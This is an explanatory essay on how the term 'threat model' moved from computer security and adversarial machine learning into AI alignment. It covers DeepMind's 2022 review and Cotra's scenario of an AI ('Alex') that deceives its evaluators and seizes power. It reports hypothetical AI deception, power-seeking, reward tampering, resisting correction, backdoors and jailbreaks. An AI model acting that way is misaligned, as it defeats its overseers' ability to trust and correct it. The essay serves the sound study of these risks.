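# "Threat model" in AI safety: what the term means and how its meaning changed

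## What a threat model is in computer security and machine learning

"Threat model" is a term from computer security that people who work on AI safety now use in at least three ways. A network engineer uses it for a statement of what an attacker can and cannot do, for example that the attacker can read every message sent over the network but cannot get into the machines at either end. An alignment researcher who asks a colleague "what's your threat model?" usually wants a story of how AI development ends in disaster. A company writing a safety policy for its AI models uses the term for a route from something a model can do, such as finding flaws in software, to a serious harm. AI alignment is the research field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Much of it concerns future artificial general intelligence (AGI), used loosely here to mean an AI system powerful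 enough to pose the risks that worry the field. The worst of these is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

Engineers use "threat model" in the attacker sense, and alignment researchers use it in the scenario sense. The attacker sense is older and more exactly defined.

### The attacker on the wire

Internet standards are published as numbered documents called RFCs ("requests for comments"), and every RFC has to include a section on security. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), which engineers usually cite as RFC 3552, explains how to write that section. It defines a threat model as a description of "the capabilities that an attacker is assumed to be able to deploy" against some resource. The description should cover what the attacker knows, how much computing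 power the attacker has, and how much of the system the attacker controls.

Designers use such a description to name the threats that concern them and to put other threats explicitly out of scope. An attacker with enough determination and resources can defeat almost any system, so designers who exclude nothing promise security they cannot deliver.

Rescorla and Korver use the Internet as their example. Protocol designers assume that nobody has broken into either of the two computers that are communicating. They also assume that an attacker can read, delete or alter any packet on the channel between them without detection, and can insert forged packets that seem to come from a trusted machine. A login protocol that sends passwords in readable form fails under this threat model, because the attacker can get the password just by listening. A thief who has planted software on the user's laptop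 to record keystrokes also gets the password, but this doesn't count as a failure of the protocol, because its designers assumed that nobody had broken into the laptop. Rescorla and Korver leave such cases out because protecting against them is extraordinarily difficult, though they add that good design can limit the damage.

An exclusion of this kind rests partly on a prediction about where attackers will go, which can become outdated. In *Challenges and Changes in the Internet Threat Model*, a draft for the body that publishes the standards, Arkko and Farrell (2020) argued that the 2003 model was still valid but no longer enough. By then most traffic on many networks was encrypted, and attackers had moved to easier targets, such as the phones, home routers and servers at the ends of the channel. They cite a 2011 attack that hit 4.5 million modems in Brazil. They also worried about endpoints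 that nobody has broken into but whose owners' interests conflict with those of users, as when an online service trades in its users' data. The 2003 model does not cover such adversaries.

### Which attackers, or which attacks

Security people also used the phrase in different senses. Adam Shostack, who helped Microsoft's product teams analyse the security of their designs, wrote on a company blog in September 2007 that one community uses "what's your threat model?" to ask which attackers you are trying to stop. Microsoft used it to ask which attacks you are trying to stop. For an online bank, an answer about attackers might be "criminals with stolen passwords but no help from inside". An answer about attacks would list threats such as someone posing as a customer or altering a payment order on its way to the server.

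In *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008), Shostack gives a practical reason to be wary of questions about attackers. An attacker's resources and motives are hard to estimate for software that runs everywhere, since different customers have different enemies. He also separates two jobs that share a name. "What's your threat model?" is a way of eliciting requirements, meaning what a product has to withstand. "Can I see your threat model analysis?" is a request for the results of searching a design for weaknesses. Searching for weaknesses is the core of threat modelling, which means working out what could go wrong with a system and what to do about it.

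Microsoft's version had four steps. Engineers first drew a diagram of how data moves through their program, marking its processes, its data stores, the outside parties it deals with, and the "trust boundaries" where one side has more privileges than the other. Next they listed the threats to each element of the diagram. Then they chose a response to each threat. They preferred a redesign, but otherwise they used a standard or custom protection or, in some cases, accepted the risk. Finally they checked that the diagram matched the finished code and that they had dealt with every threat.

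For the second step they had a checklist called STRIDE, which goes back to work by Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg at Microsoft in 1999. The letters stand for:

- spoofing, or posing as someone else
- tampering with data
- repudiation, or denying that one did something
- information disclosure
- denial of service, or making the system unavailable
- elevation of privilege, or gaining rights one should not have

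The type of element determined which of the six threats the engineers looked for. With a log file, they worried about repudiation and about someone deleting the log. The checklist existed because most of the people doing the work were not security experts, and telling them to "think like an attacker" had not helped. Shostack compares that instruction to telling security experts to think like a professional chef.

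Engineers can complete a thorough STRIDE analysis without saying who the attacker is or deciding which attackers the product is supposed to withstand. A threat model in Rescorla and Korver's sense has to state which attackers those are. Shostack declined to say which usage was correct and thought approaches could only be more or less useful.

### Goals, knowledge and capabilities

Researchers in adversarial machine learning, who study attacks on systems that learn from data, adopted the attacker sense of the term and made it more precise. Much of their work concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err, such as a photograph that a classifier mislabels because of changes too slight for people to notice. In the 2010s researchers proposed many defences against these, but others soon showed that most did not work. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating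 Adversarial Robustness*, attributed much of this to poor evaluation and asked that every defence come with a threat model stating the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

The attacker's goal may be to cause any error or one particular error. People who build malware detectors worry much more about a malicious program passing as harmless than about the reverse. The attacker's knowledge ranges from "white-box" access, where the attacker knows the model and all its parameters, to "black-box" access, where the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. At every level of access, Carlini and colleagues want defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, which cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. A defender may keep a small secret, like an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. The attacker's capabilities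 are what the attacker may alter, and by how much. They need a limit, because an attacker who can rewrite the model's parameters, or swap a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog, will get past any defence of this type.

Researchers should state a threat model for scientific reasons as much as for security, because a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could contradict it. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a proposed defence is often either impossible or trivially easy to falsify. Suppose a team claims only that its image classifier is "robust". A critic can black out a whole picture, show that the classifier fails and declare the claim false, but this result is uninformative. Or the team can answer every failure by saying it never had that attacker in mind, so that no experiment can contradict the claim. Describing the attacker in advance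 prevents both. Researchers who only want to measure a model's worst-case behaviour also need a threat model, even if they have no interest in security, because they must specify which cases they are considering.

### A worked example

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of colour photographs in ten classes, each 32 pixels by 32. Every pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255. A complete threat model for a classifier of these photographs could assume an attacker who wants to cause any wrong label and knows everything about the classifier and its defence. This attacker may change each colour value in an ordinary photograph by at most 8 out of 255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

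One common measure of how well a classifier holds up is the worst loss the attacker can cause within the limit, averaged over photographs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{X}}\left[\max_{x' :\ \mathcal{D}(x,x')\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\right]$$

In the formula, $x$ is the original photograph, $y$ is its correct label, $x'$ is the altered photograph, and $f$ is the classifier. The loss $L$ measures how wrong the classifier's answer is; in the simplest version it is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The distance $\mathcal{D}(x,x')$ is here the largest change to any single colour value, and $\epsilon$ is the limit of 8. The "max" is the largest loss that any alteration within the limit can cause, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages this over photographs drawn from the data $\mathcal{X}$. With the simple loss, the result is the share of photographs on which the attacker can force a mistake,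 and accuracy under attack is one minus that share.

Nobody can compute this by brute force. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, and each can take up to 17 settings within the limit (eight steps up, eight down, or no change). That allows up to 17 to the power 3,072 versions of a single picture, a number with about 3,780 digits. Evaluators therefore search for harmful versions. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a critic needs to find only one way past a defence, while the defender has to show that there is none.

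One defence tested in that paper recoded every colour value as a row of ones and zeros before passing it to the classifier. Earlier tests had measured its accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 50% within the 0.031 limit. Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 0% within the same limit, and to 1% with a limit about half as large. They used the same photographs and gave the attacker only the powers the threat model allowed, so the claim of 50% accuracy was false. They examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference in this way, each under the threat model its designers had chosen. Six failed completely and one failed in part. The claims for the other two held, and the better of those kept 47% accuracy at the 0.031 limit.

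In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested a CIFAR-10 classifier trained to resist small changes to pixel values. It labelled 80.21% of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 20.98% when they rotated each photograph by the most damaging angle they could find, up to 30 degrees either way. A classifier without this training scored 24.71% on the same rotation test, so the training gave no protection against rotation.

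This does not refute a claim about small pixel changes, which can be true even if the classifier is easy to fool in other ways. Rotating a picture moves its edges across the pixel grid, which shifts many colour values by far more than 8. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack breaks a defence only if it stays within the defence's stated threat model. They still call results from outside it important and useful, because these can show that a system has limited value in practice.

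### Unrealistic attackers and undefined ones

A true claim about an attacker is of little use if no such attacker exists. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make changes too small to notice, and they could not find a compelling one. People who illegally stream boxing matches can crop the picture or film a television screen because their viewers put up with it. Spammers write their messages from scratch rather than making small changes to existing ones. The favourite example in the literature was a stop sign subtly altered to fool a self-driving car, but Gilmer and colleagues note that knocking the sign over is easier, needs no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Designers have to make cars cope with missing signs anyway. A classifier that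 handles tiny malicious changes better but ordinary signs worse would not obviously be an improvement.

Carlini and colleagues concede that an attacker restricted to small changes is highly limited and does not match real threats well. But they argue that a model which fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too, so studying them is a precise and necessary first step. That is a good reason to study the problem, but not to advertise the results as security. Gilmer and colleagues were criticizing that practice, and did not object to studying small changes for other purposes.

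*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compares the assumptions in attack research with industry practice. Between April and July 2023, 271 people who work with AI in industry completed all or part of an anonymous 43-question survey. It asked, among other things, whether third parties could access a system's training data, model, inputs and outputs. The researchers compared the answers with the assumptions behind six much-studied types of attack. All six were possible in some systems, but the literature often assumed that attackers had more access than they do in practice. Outsiders had access to both the model and its inputs, as the attacker in the pixel example does, in only 4.1% of cases. They had the access needed for a black-box attack, which does not require the model itself, in 34.6% of cases. Most published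 black-box attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents reported allowing a number in that range. Far more allowed no queries, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number.

These figures are rough. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts, social media and online communities, and they counted only third-party access, which leaves out insiders and anyone who steals a copy of the model. Kerckhoffs' principle still applies even if fully informed attackers are rare, because defenders assume such an attacker in order to learn how bad the worst case is.

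Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have since turned the complaint around. Two groups argued independently in early 2025 that researchers now study attackers who are realistic enough but whose limits nobody can pin down. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper they first posted in February 2025, contrast the old rule of 8 out of 255 with what has replaced it, and the difficulty reaches every part of the scheme:

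- **Goals.** A wrong label is easy to check. A "harmful" answer has no formal definition, and people disagree about what counts as one.
- **Capabilities.** The pixel limit made sense because the correct answer depended on the picture, which therefore had to stay recognisably the same. A developer who wants a model never to give instructions for explosives wants that whatever the user types. There is no original input to stay close to, so researchers almost always let the attacker write anything, and some let the attacker retrain the model as well. Yet not everything can count as an attack. A user who asks a model to repeat a harmful text that the user has just supplied may well succeed, and has found no new weakness.
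- **Knowledge.** Companies run many of the leading models behind an interface and change them without notice, so outsiders often cannot tell exactly what they have tested.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, add that evaluators have lost a useful check. With images, they could remove the limit on how much an attacker may change the picture. An attacker who can replace the whole picture should always succeed, so a defence that still seemed to hold was a sign of a faulty test. Automated attacks on language models often failed even without any limit, while skilled people succeeded by hand, so a failed automated attack was weak evidence that a defence was strong.

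Rando and colleagues disagree with researchers who welcome the change as a move from toy problems to real security. They argue that even the toy problem of small pixel changes remains largely unsolved after a decade, and that a field that cannot make progress on narrow, formal questions has little hope with vaguer ones. They want researchers to state whether each paper aims at real-world security or scientific understanding, and readers to judge it accordingly. Schwinn and colleagues want more researchers to work on small problems with checkable answers, such as whether an attacker can get a model to reveal a key that its developers trained it to withhold. They admit that this has the drawback Gilmer and colleagues had complained of: people working by hand on real systems have found weaknesses in language models that automated attacks had missed.

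## A story of how AI causes catastrophe: the alignment meaning and DeepMind's 2022 review

On 14 February 2021 Rohin Shah, who had recently joined the safety team at the AI company DeepMind, gave an online talk about threat models. The announcement, *Rohin Shah at the SSC Online Meetup* (2021), describes a threat model, roughly, as a story that runs from today's world to an existential catastrophe caused by AI. Shah's slides, *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment* (2021), divide the story into a development model, which is an account of how we get AGI, and a risk model, which is an account of how that AGI leads to catastrophe.

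Most of Shah's examples have only one half of a threat model. One old worry in the field is the "utility maximiser", a system that picks whichever plan scores highest on some numerical measure of outcomes. Its risk model is that most plans go better with more power and resources, so the system tries to get them. It has no development model, and Shah's slide gives only a shrug emoticon for how likely AGI is to look like this. For language models, and for systems that learn by trial and error, the missing half is the risk model. Shah thought both were plausible routes to AGI, but without a risk model he could not say which safety measures would help, and the slide has another shrug.

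Shah's own threat model has both halves. Neural networks trained on many different tasks develop general skills. Then the world changes, as when a pandemic arrives, and such a system uses its skills to adapt. It still has large effects on the world but no longer does what people want. Shah insisted that both halves must be about the same AGI, although he left the term "deliberately vague" about how powerful the system is. He also conceded that the field did not yet have compelling examples of either half.

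A commenter on a later overview of alignment research believed that Shah had introduced the term to the field. This may well be right, since earlier written uses in the scenario sense are hard to find, though people often use a phrase in conversation long before it appears in a title. Stories of AI catastrophe are older than this use of the term, and so is the comparison with computer security. *AI safety mindset*, an article in the mid-2010s online encyclopedia Arbital, compares designing a smarter-than-human AI to facing an intelligent opponent in cryptography. Less than six weeks after Shah's talk, Steven Byrnes answered his call with a post titled *My AGI Threat Model* (2021). Its three parts are how people develop AGI, what the AGI then looks like, and what might go catastrophically wrong.

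### What changed from the attacker sense

Security engineers defend a system against a separate attacker that they did not build, but in an alignment story the system itself may become the adversary. Arbital describes the designers' task as configuring a very capable AI in a way that does not make it adversarial.

Alignment stories also drop the limit on capabilities. Shah, for example, declined to say how powerful AGI would be. Very little is out of scope. A network designer can leave a thief with access to the laptop for someone else to deal with, but an alignment researcher who picks one story of catastrophe can't justify ignoring the others in the same way.

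Athalye and colleagues could show that a defence failed against exactly the attacker its designers had described. Critics can't test a story about future AI this way, so they mostly argue about whether its steps are plausible. Alignment researchers also disagreed about what "threat model" covered. Some used it for the full set of threats a person considered possible, and others for one part of that set. One defender of the narrower use pointed out that security engineers also pick one set of attacker capabilities out of many, but admitted that the analogy was imperfect, because engineers hope their choice covers every threat they expect to meet.

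This loose usage appears in *Threat Models (AI)*, a page that collects posts under that label on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion takes place. The page defines a threat model as "a story of how a particular risk (e.g. AI) plays out". It then gives Shah's two-part definition as what a threat model "ideally" is, so a story with only one of the two parts still counts as a threat model. Forum users write these pages. An earlier, undated version by Pfau, Multicore and Quinn, *Threat Models*, has almost the same text, most of it by Quinn, but no "(AI)" in the title. The latest edit, by a user called Ruby, dates from 14 December 2024.

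Users have filed many kinds of writing there. Some posts are stories in Shah's sense, such as Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like" from 2019. Others are lists of arguments, like Eliezer Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities". Users have also filed a survey about risk scenarios, a workshop announcement, an essay on free software, and a post about whether an epidemic of prion disease in deer will spread to humans. The deer post has nothing to do with AI, but it fits the page's first sentence because it is about how a particular risk might play out.

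### DeepMind sorts ten threat models

On 1 November 2022, eight members of DeepMind's safety team published two posts on threat models. In *Threat Model Literature Review*, Kenton, Shah, Lindner and colleagues (2022) summarised ten threat models and listed the strengths and weaknesses of each, judging them only by how well they help in choosing research projects. The companion post, *Clarifying AI X-risk* (2022), where "X-risk" is short for existential risk, sorted the ten by the technical cause of the problem and the path from that cause to catastrophe. It also added a threat model that the team could agree on.

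One technical cause is specification gaming, in which a model misbehaves because its training feedback rewarded the wrong thing. For example, a model that learns from human approval may learn to play down evidence of its own mistakes, because people give higher ratings to answers that look good. DeepMind counts a failure as specification gaming if any of the feedback on the actual training data was bad. Feedback is good if it rewards exactly the outputs that a competent, well-motivated AI would choose. DeepMind admitted that a single bad rating among a huge number meets this test, even if that rating made no difference.

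The other cause is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a situation unlike its training data but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. The term excludes cases where the system simply breaks down, because it must still be acting competently.

DeepMind judges feedback without considering the reasoning behind an output. If a deceptive system hides its aims and gives perfect answers throughout training, the feedback that rewarded those answers was good by DeepMind's definition. If the system later acts against its designers, the failure therefore counts as goal misgeneralisation.

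The team set criteria for two paths to catastrophe. In misaligned power-seeking, a system gains power in unintended ways because power serves a goal its designers did not intend. On the other path, catastrophe comes from complicated interactions between multiple systems that people depend on heavily and cannot easily stop or replace. Having several AI systems in a story is not enough to put it on this path, since the team expected that in every realistic story. The team said it had not analysed this path much. It also left out stories in which the main trouble is people's bad decisions about how to use AI.

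A story can involve either technical cause or both, which gives a table with six cells:

- **Both causes, leading to misaligned power-seeking:** five threat models, by Joseph Carlsmith, Ajeya Cotra, Richard Ngo, Christiano (the second part of "What failure looks like") and Shah.
- **Goal misgeneralisation alone, leading to misaligned power-seeking:** two. Nate Soares expects that at some point an AI's abilities will advance so far that the methods for directing its goals stop working. Evan Hubinger argues that training is likely to produce systems that behave well only for strategic reasons.
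- **Specification gaming alone, leading to misaligned power-seeking:** one, by Cohen and colleagues, in which an AI tampers with the sensor that delivers its reward.
- **Specification gaming alone, leading to catastrophe through multiple systems:** two. Andrew Critch imagines automated companies competing to produce more until they exhaust the land, water and air that people need. In the first part of Christiano's post, AI systems pursue easily measured targets so well that human values gradually stop shaping society.
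- **Goal misgeneralisation alone, leading to catastrophe through multiple systems:** none.
- **Both causes, leading to catastrophe through multiple systems:** none.

DeepMind put question marks in the two empty cells and said it would be interesting to see threat models that filled them. The definitions don't rule out such threat models.

Some of the placements are debatable. The review calls Soares's story ambiguous because it may also involve specification gaming. Christiano's later comments suggested that he had imagined power-seeking in the first part of his post as well, but the team analysed a version without it, partly because that version differed most from the other stories. Cohen and colleagues' story does not clearly meet the test for specification gaming. In their example, an AI gets reward for keeping a room at a set temperature, with the reward based on a thermometer reading.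 The reward could depend on the room's temperature or on the number the thermometer shows, and the AI experiments to find out which. Every reward it received before interfering with the thermometer may have been correct.

Because so many entries fell in one cell, DeepMind suggested that alignment researchers agree more than their disputes imply. They do seem to agree on the outline, in which flawed training produces a system with the wrong goal and that system seeks power. But the team had picked the most popular writings, one of the five entries was Shah's own, and the team thought Cotra's post might already cover everything in Ngo's. This agreement is useful for planning research, but it is weak evidence that the outline is true.

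### Two entries under Shah's definition

Carlsmith's report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, is about systems that outperform the best humans at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand how having power over people would affect those plans. Carlsmith breaks the argument into six claims:

1. Building such systems will become possible and affordable.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
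3. It will be much harder to build ones that do not seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of them will seek power in ways that do great damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth.
5. This will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gives each claim a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold, starting with 65% for the first. He multiplies these to get about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. In May 2022 he raised this estimate to more than 10%.

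In Shah's terms, nearly all of this is a risk model. Kenton and colleagues list "Lack of development model" as a weakness and ask how anyone came to build such systems. They complain that the 65% has little detail behind it, and that the report ignores recent progress in machine learning and is hard to turn into concrete research questions. They also suspect that the method gives answers that are too low, because people are rarely confident enough to put a claim near 100%, and even six claims at 90% each multiply to only 53%. But they praise the division into claims because it helps people estimate probabilities and find exactly where they disagree, which was much closer to Carlsmith's purpose than choosing laboratory projects.

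Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) supplies both halves of a threat model. In her development model, a company trains one large neural network on a wide variety of work, such as programming and writing novels, and uses people's judgements of the results to steer the training. She calls this method "human feedback on diverse tasks". She assumes that companies race to train powerful models as fast as they can, that the method keeps working until the models can advance science by themselves, and that companies take only basic and obvious precautions against a takeover.

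Her risk model follows one AI model, "Alex", through five steps. The company trains Alex to be competent and to behave in ways that human evaluators consider safe. Alex becomes good at creative planning towards long-term goals. It then learns that it is a machine learning model and works out how its evaluators think. From then on it gets more reward by looking safe than by being safe, so it deceives them while they are in control. Once many copies of Alex are doing research and human control weakens, it has a motive to take power, whether it wants reward or something else. The first two steps come from the assumptions about weak precautions and the training method, and the other three seem to follow from those two. The race between companies explains why warning signs do not stop the process.

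The reviewers praised Cotra for being very clear about her assumptions. They also wondered whether her development model was an unnecessary detail, since any method that produced a competent, creative planner would create a similar threat. This criticism and their seemingly inconsistent complaint about Carlsmith point to a trade-off. A detailed development model gives researchers something to test on existing systems, but it goes out of date if the technology develops differently, a worry the reviewers raised about Ngo's entry.

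Shah's entry, which had not been public before, goes to the other extreme. He replaces all of modern training with a much cruder procedure: change a neural network's parameters at random, keep the change if the network does better on a difficult task, and repeat a vast number of times. He claims that whatever method leads to AGI will have similar safety properties, whether it is scaling up language models, training a system to learn tens of thousands of tasks, or having many AI agents compete in a complex environment. The story would therefore still apply if the most likely route to AGI changed. However, the review notes that this abstraction makes it harder to judge how likely the story is with current technology.

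### The consensus threat model

The team then looked for its own threat model by asking which story would most likely be true, given that misaligned AI had caused an existential catastrophe. This is different from asking how likely such a catastrophe is. A fire inspector can think that the wiring would probably be the cause if a certain house burned down, and still think a fire there is unlikely.

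For the development model, DeepMind expected AGI to come from larger versions of existing systems, with few further fundamental innovations. These systems are neural networks that companies train on very large amounts of data and then adjust by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people prefer.

In the risk model, both technical causes contribute, goal misgeneralisation somewhat more. They produce a "misaligned consequentialist", a system that compares possible plans and picks the one whose outcome best serves a goal its designers did not intend. The system seeks power, and people fail to catch it because it pretends to share their goals and because it will be hard to work out what a neural network is doing internally. Important people do not understand the warning signs, so society responds inadequately. The team put "perhaps" before several details, including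 the idea that the dangerous planning arises mainly when the system is adjusted using human feedback, because the tasks at that stage reward planning more than the initial training does.

Cotra's threat model was the closest of the ten to this one. The team deliberately kept its version less specific, because more detail makes a threat model more likely to be wrong and can distract from the essentials. It also noted that researchers still disagreed about how difficult alignment is and what would count as a solution, and agreeing on how AI could cause catastrophe does not settle either question.

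### What its authors thought later

Victoria Krakovna, one of the eight authors, later reviewed *Clarifying AI X-risk* and still endorsed both the sorting and the consensus threat model. She was less sure about the deception, because it requires a system that pursues goals quite consistently, and she did not know how likely that was to arise in large language models compared with other ways AI could cause catastrophe. She also considered a newer story by Soares, in which honesty is hard to separate from general ability. She would probably classify it as specification gaming, assuming no feedback could reliably distinguish deceptive from honest behaviour. But she thought it could be goal misgeneralisation if honesty is too incoherent a concept for a system to extend to new situations.

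DeepMind's April 2025 paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, kept the same two causes of misalignment. It listed misalignment as one of four kinds of risk, along with misuse, mistakes and structural risks, so it covered some of the human decisions that the 2022 posts had left out.

Shah, by then head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, expressed a broader doubt in a December 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, which 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, published in June 2026. Speaking only for himself, Shah said he found catastrophic misalignment plausible enough to work on but had seen no compelling argument that it happens by default. He agreed that companies could quite easily train a system to deceive people by accident. But he expected them to use reinforcement learning on tasks lasting a week or perhaps a month, rather than a year. He therefore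 thought the natural prediction was a system that cheats to get a high score within the week, since taking over the world only makes sense for a system with much longer-range goals. Still, he knew of no argument that ruled out the possibility that short-range deception might grow into long-range ambition.

Many present-day examples of AI scheming did not change his mind because, when he examined them, they looked more like role-play, or like a system defending values it might be right to have. The good behavior of current models did not reassure him either, because the problems that first worried him concern systems whose reasoning people can no longer follow, and he did not think such systems existed yet.

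None of this contradicts the 2022 consensus, which described the most likely route to a catastrophe without settling how likely a catastrophe was. Shah's doubt is partly about the development model, since it depends on how long training tasks last. Ngo's threat model, one of the five in the crowded cell, assumes that companies will train AI on longer and longer tasks, and that this will weaken human oversight and make misaligned goals more advantageous. If Ngo is right about the training, Shah's main reason for expecting only short-range cheating is much weaker.

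## Whether alignment research should start from a threat model

Shah defined "threat model" to give advice on choosing alignment research projects. Alignment researchers want to prevent problems in a technology that nobody has built yet, and they find it hard to tell which projects will help. In the abstract on *Rohin Shah at the SSC Online Meetup*, Shah proposed starting from a good threat model and judging each project by how much less likely it makes the story in that model.

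### What each half of the story is for

Shah argues that researchers need a development model to tell whether a solution would apply to the systems people actually build, and a risk model to know which failure to prevent. Shah adds that both models must describe the same AGI to form a coherent story.

The utility maximiser argument has only a risk model, but that is enough to suggest remedies. Designers could make the system settle for a good enough plan, penalise it for large effects on the world, or have it learn the right goal from how people behave. Even if these remedies worked perfectly on a utility maximiser, they might be useless for AGI, because nobody has shown that AGI will be one.

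Deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error, lacks a risk model. The risk model for utility maximisers applies to it only if trial-and-error training produces utility maximisers, which requires a separate argument.

Shah's own story, about a trained system that goes wrong when the world changes, leads to a list of projects:

- training on the right objective
- interpretability, which means examining the inside of a network, here to check that it learned the intended concept
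- adversarial training, or searching for cases where the system generalises badly
- choosing training data and network designs that make it generalise well
- getting the system to recognise unfamiliar situations and fall back on safe behaviour

Each project targets a step in the story. Shah thought AGI would more likely than not come from networks trained on varied data, though he called this debatable.

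Christiano gave an example of what a risk model can add in *AMA* ("ask me anything"), an online question session that opened on 30 April 2021. Asked for the most important thing alignment researchers had learned in ten years, he named the argument that training will probably produce a system that is "trying" to do something, and that the system may perform well in training regardless of what it is trying to do. Researchers who relied only on experiments might miss this problem altogether, but alignment researchers were at least looking for it because they had the argument first.

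### Where one threat model ends and another begins

Anyone who judges projects by a threat model has to know how much of the danger it covers. In the same session Neel Nanda, who was then trying to get into alignment research, asked why people had written so little about concrete threat models and which compelling ones were missing. Christiano had no good answer, partly because he used the term differently. He thought of a threat model as one person's map of all the threats, which people can make for themselves, rather than as one item on a short list that researchers have yet to discover.

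Shah replied that Nanda meant one piece of the map, and drew the imperfect comparison with security engineers. Christiano then considered how the term would apply in its security sense. A threat might be a particular team of hackers, and a threat model might be that they know one or two undisclosed software flaws, want to steal information or shut down a service, and may have a helper inside the company who is not an administrator. So many descriptions like this are possible that threat models would far outnumber threats.

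Under Christiano's usage, Shah's test is how much a project reduces the total danger as one person sees it. Hardly anyone would object to that test, but it gives little guidance. The test is more specific under Shah's own usage, but the result depends on how people divide the danger into pieces.

"You get what you measure" is a hard case. It comes from the first part of Christiano's "What failure looks like" and describes AI systems that pursue easily measured targets. Nanda's *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape* lists it as one of three prominent threat models. The other two are the "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it has enough power to take over, and failures of coordination in a world with many AI systems. Nanda compares the way a bad target could become permanent to fossil fuels, which people struggle to give up because so much depends on them.

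A commenter objected that this explains why people would keep using AI, but not why they would keep using AI with the wrong targets. YouTube's recommendation system, for example, first maximised clicks, and the company later changed it to learn from people's feedback as well. For a mistake to last forever, something has to stop people from correcting it. The commenter considered five possible obstacles and concluded that only one, AI systems resisting correction, would plausibly turn misaligned AI into an existential catastrophe. In that case, "you get what you measure" is a kind of misaligned power-seeking, and a method that reliably prevented power-seeking would deal with both. Christiano agreed.

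A critic of DeepMind's consensus threat model thought the dependence ran the other way. The critic argued that training on human approval already rewards a system for deceiving people, even if it doesn't plan or want power. Companies would then hand more and more of the economy to such systems because they are profitable, and the ones that gain power by deceiving people would tend to make the most money. If the critic is right, a researcher who looked only for systems that scheme and plan could succeed and still not prevent a disaster. The commenter has the better argument about permanence, since even the critic's story ends with systems that gain power. But the critic attributes the disaster to the market and ordinary training, which suggests different research.

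### Misuse and misalignment

Most people who classify AI threats first separate misuse, where people use AI to do harm, from misalignment, where the AI does harm of its own accord. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) proposed dropping the distinction. He argued that as AI systems become agents that act by themselves, a person who wants to misuse one will mostly just give it a task, and from then on the harm will look much the same as if the AI had started it.

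Much of the technical work is also similar. Companies have to monitor both what users ask for and what AI systems do, and can use many of the same tools for both. A system that hides its aims until a certain moment resembles one with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone has planted to change its behaviour. In both cases researchers need to find the inputs that cause the change. One AI secretly sending another a message that makes it misbehave is like a person "jailbreaking" a chatbot, or getting past its safeguards with a carefully worded request.

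Ngo thinks that for governments, who is involved matters more. Someone worried about terrorists making biological weapons may want to keep powerful models from being published. But Ngo says that states have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, and that they will have powerful AI whether or not anyone publishes it. Someone worried about states might therefore want more open models, to help with defence. Who is involved also matters for misalignment, since a misaligned system on a single server in the Bahamas is a different threat from one that an army has deployed widely. Ngo suggests thinking instead about "misaligned coalitions", groups of people and AI systems that try to grab power illegitimately, regardless of who is in charge within the group. He says he has no clear classification of these coalitions, beyond noting that they range from small to large.

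This is a good argument about monitoring and policy, but it is less convincing for the researchers Shah was addressing. Ngo concedes that the two cases differ in "the very first bit", where the harmful aim comes from, and that is what many alignment researchers study. Better training feedback might stop a system from acquiring a bad goal of its own, but it will not change a terrorist's goals. Nearly all of Shah's five projects are attempts to fix that first bit.

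### How detailed a story should be

Christiano offered several guesses about why people write so few concrete stories. The main one was that "Anything concrete is almost certainly wrong", so writers prefer vaguer stories that are more likely to be true. He also guessed that it is demoralising to publish a detailed story when somebody with the right background will spot an obvious mistake, and readers may hold the mistake against the writer's whole view. Such stories also take a long time to write, and it isn't clear what anyone does with them afterwards. Most researchers have a more specific idea of how their work will help and would rather do that work. Many of the people most interested in the future expect AI to improve so fast that they think there is little left to describe.

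Christiano spoke from experience, since he had written several stories of AI catastrophe and had said they were not his best predictions. When someone asked for his best guess, he described a messier scenario in which people don't even follow the best available practices and things gradually get out of control while everyone shouts about it.

Nanda was surprised to hear that researchers might not need such stories, because he had assumed that different threat models led them to different projects. He later wrote that a specific story gives researchers direction even if they know it is flawed in many ways, and that work on a vague problem easily loses focus without one. A story can be a poor forecast and still be a good guide. Someone planning a fire drill imagines a fire in a particular room, and the drill is still useful if the fire starts somewhere else. But the drill won't help much if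 the building is more likely to flood.

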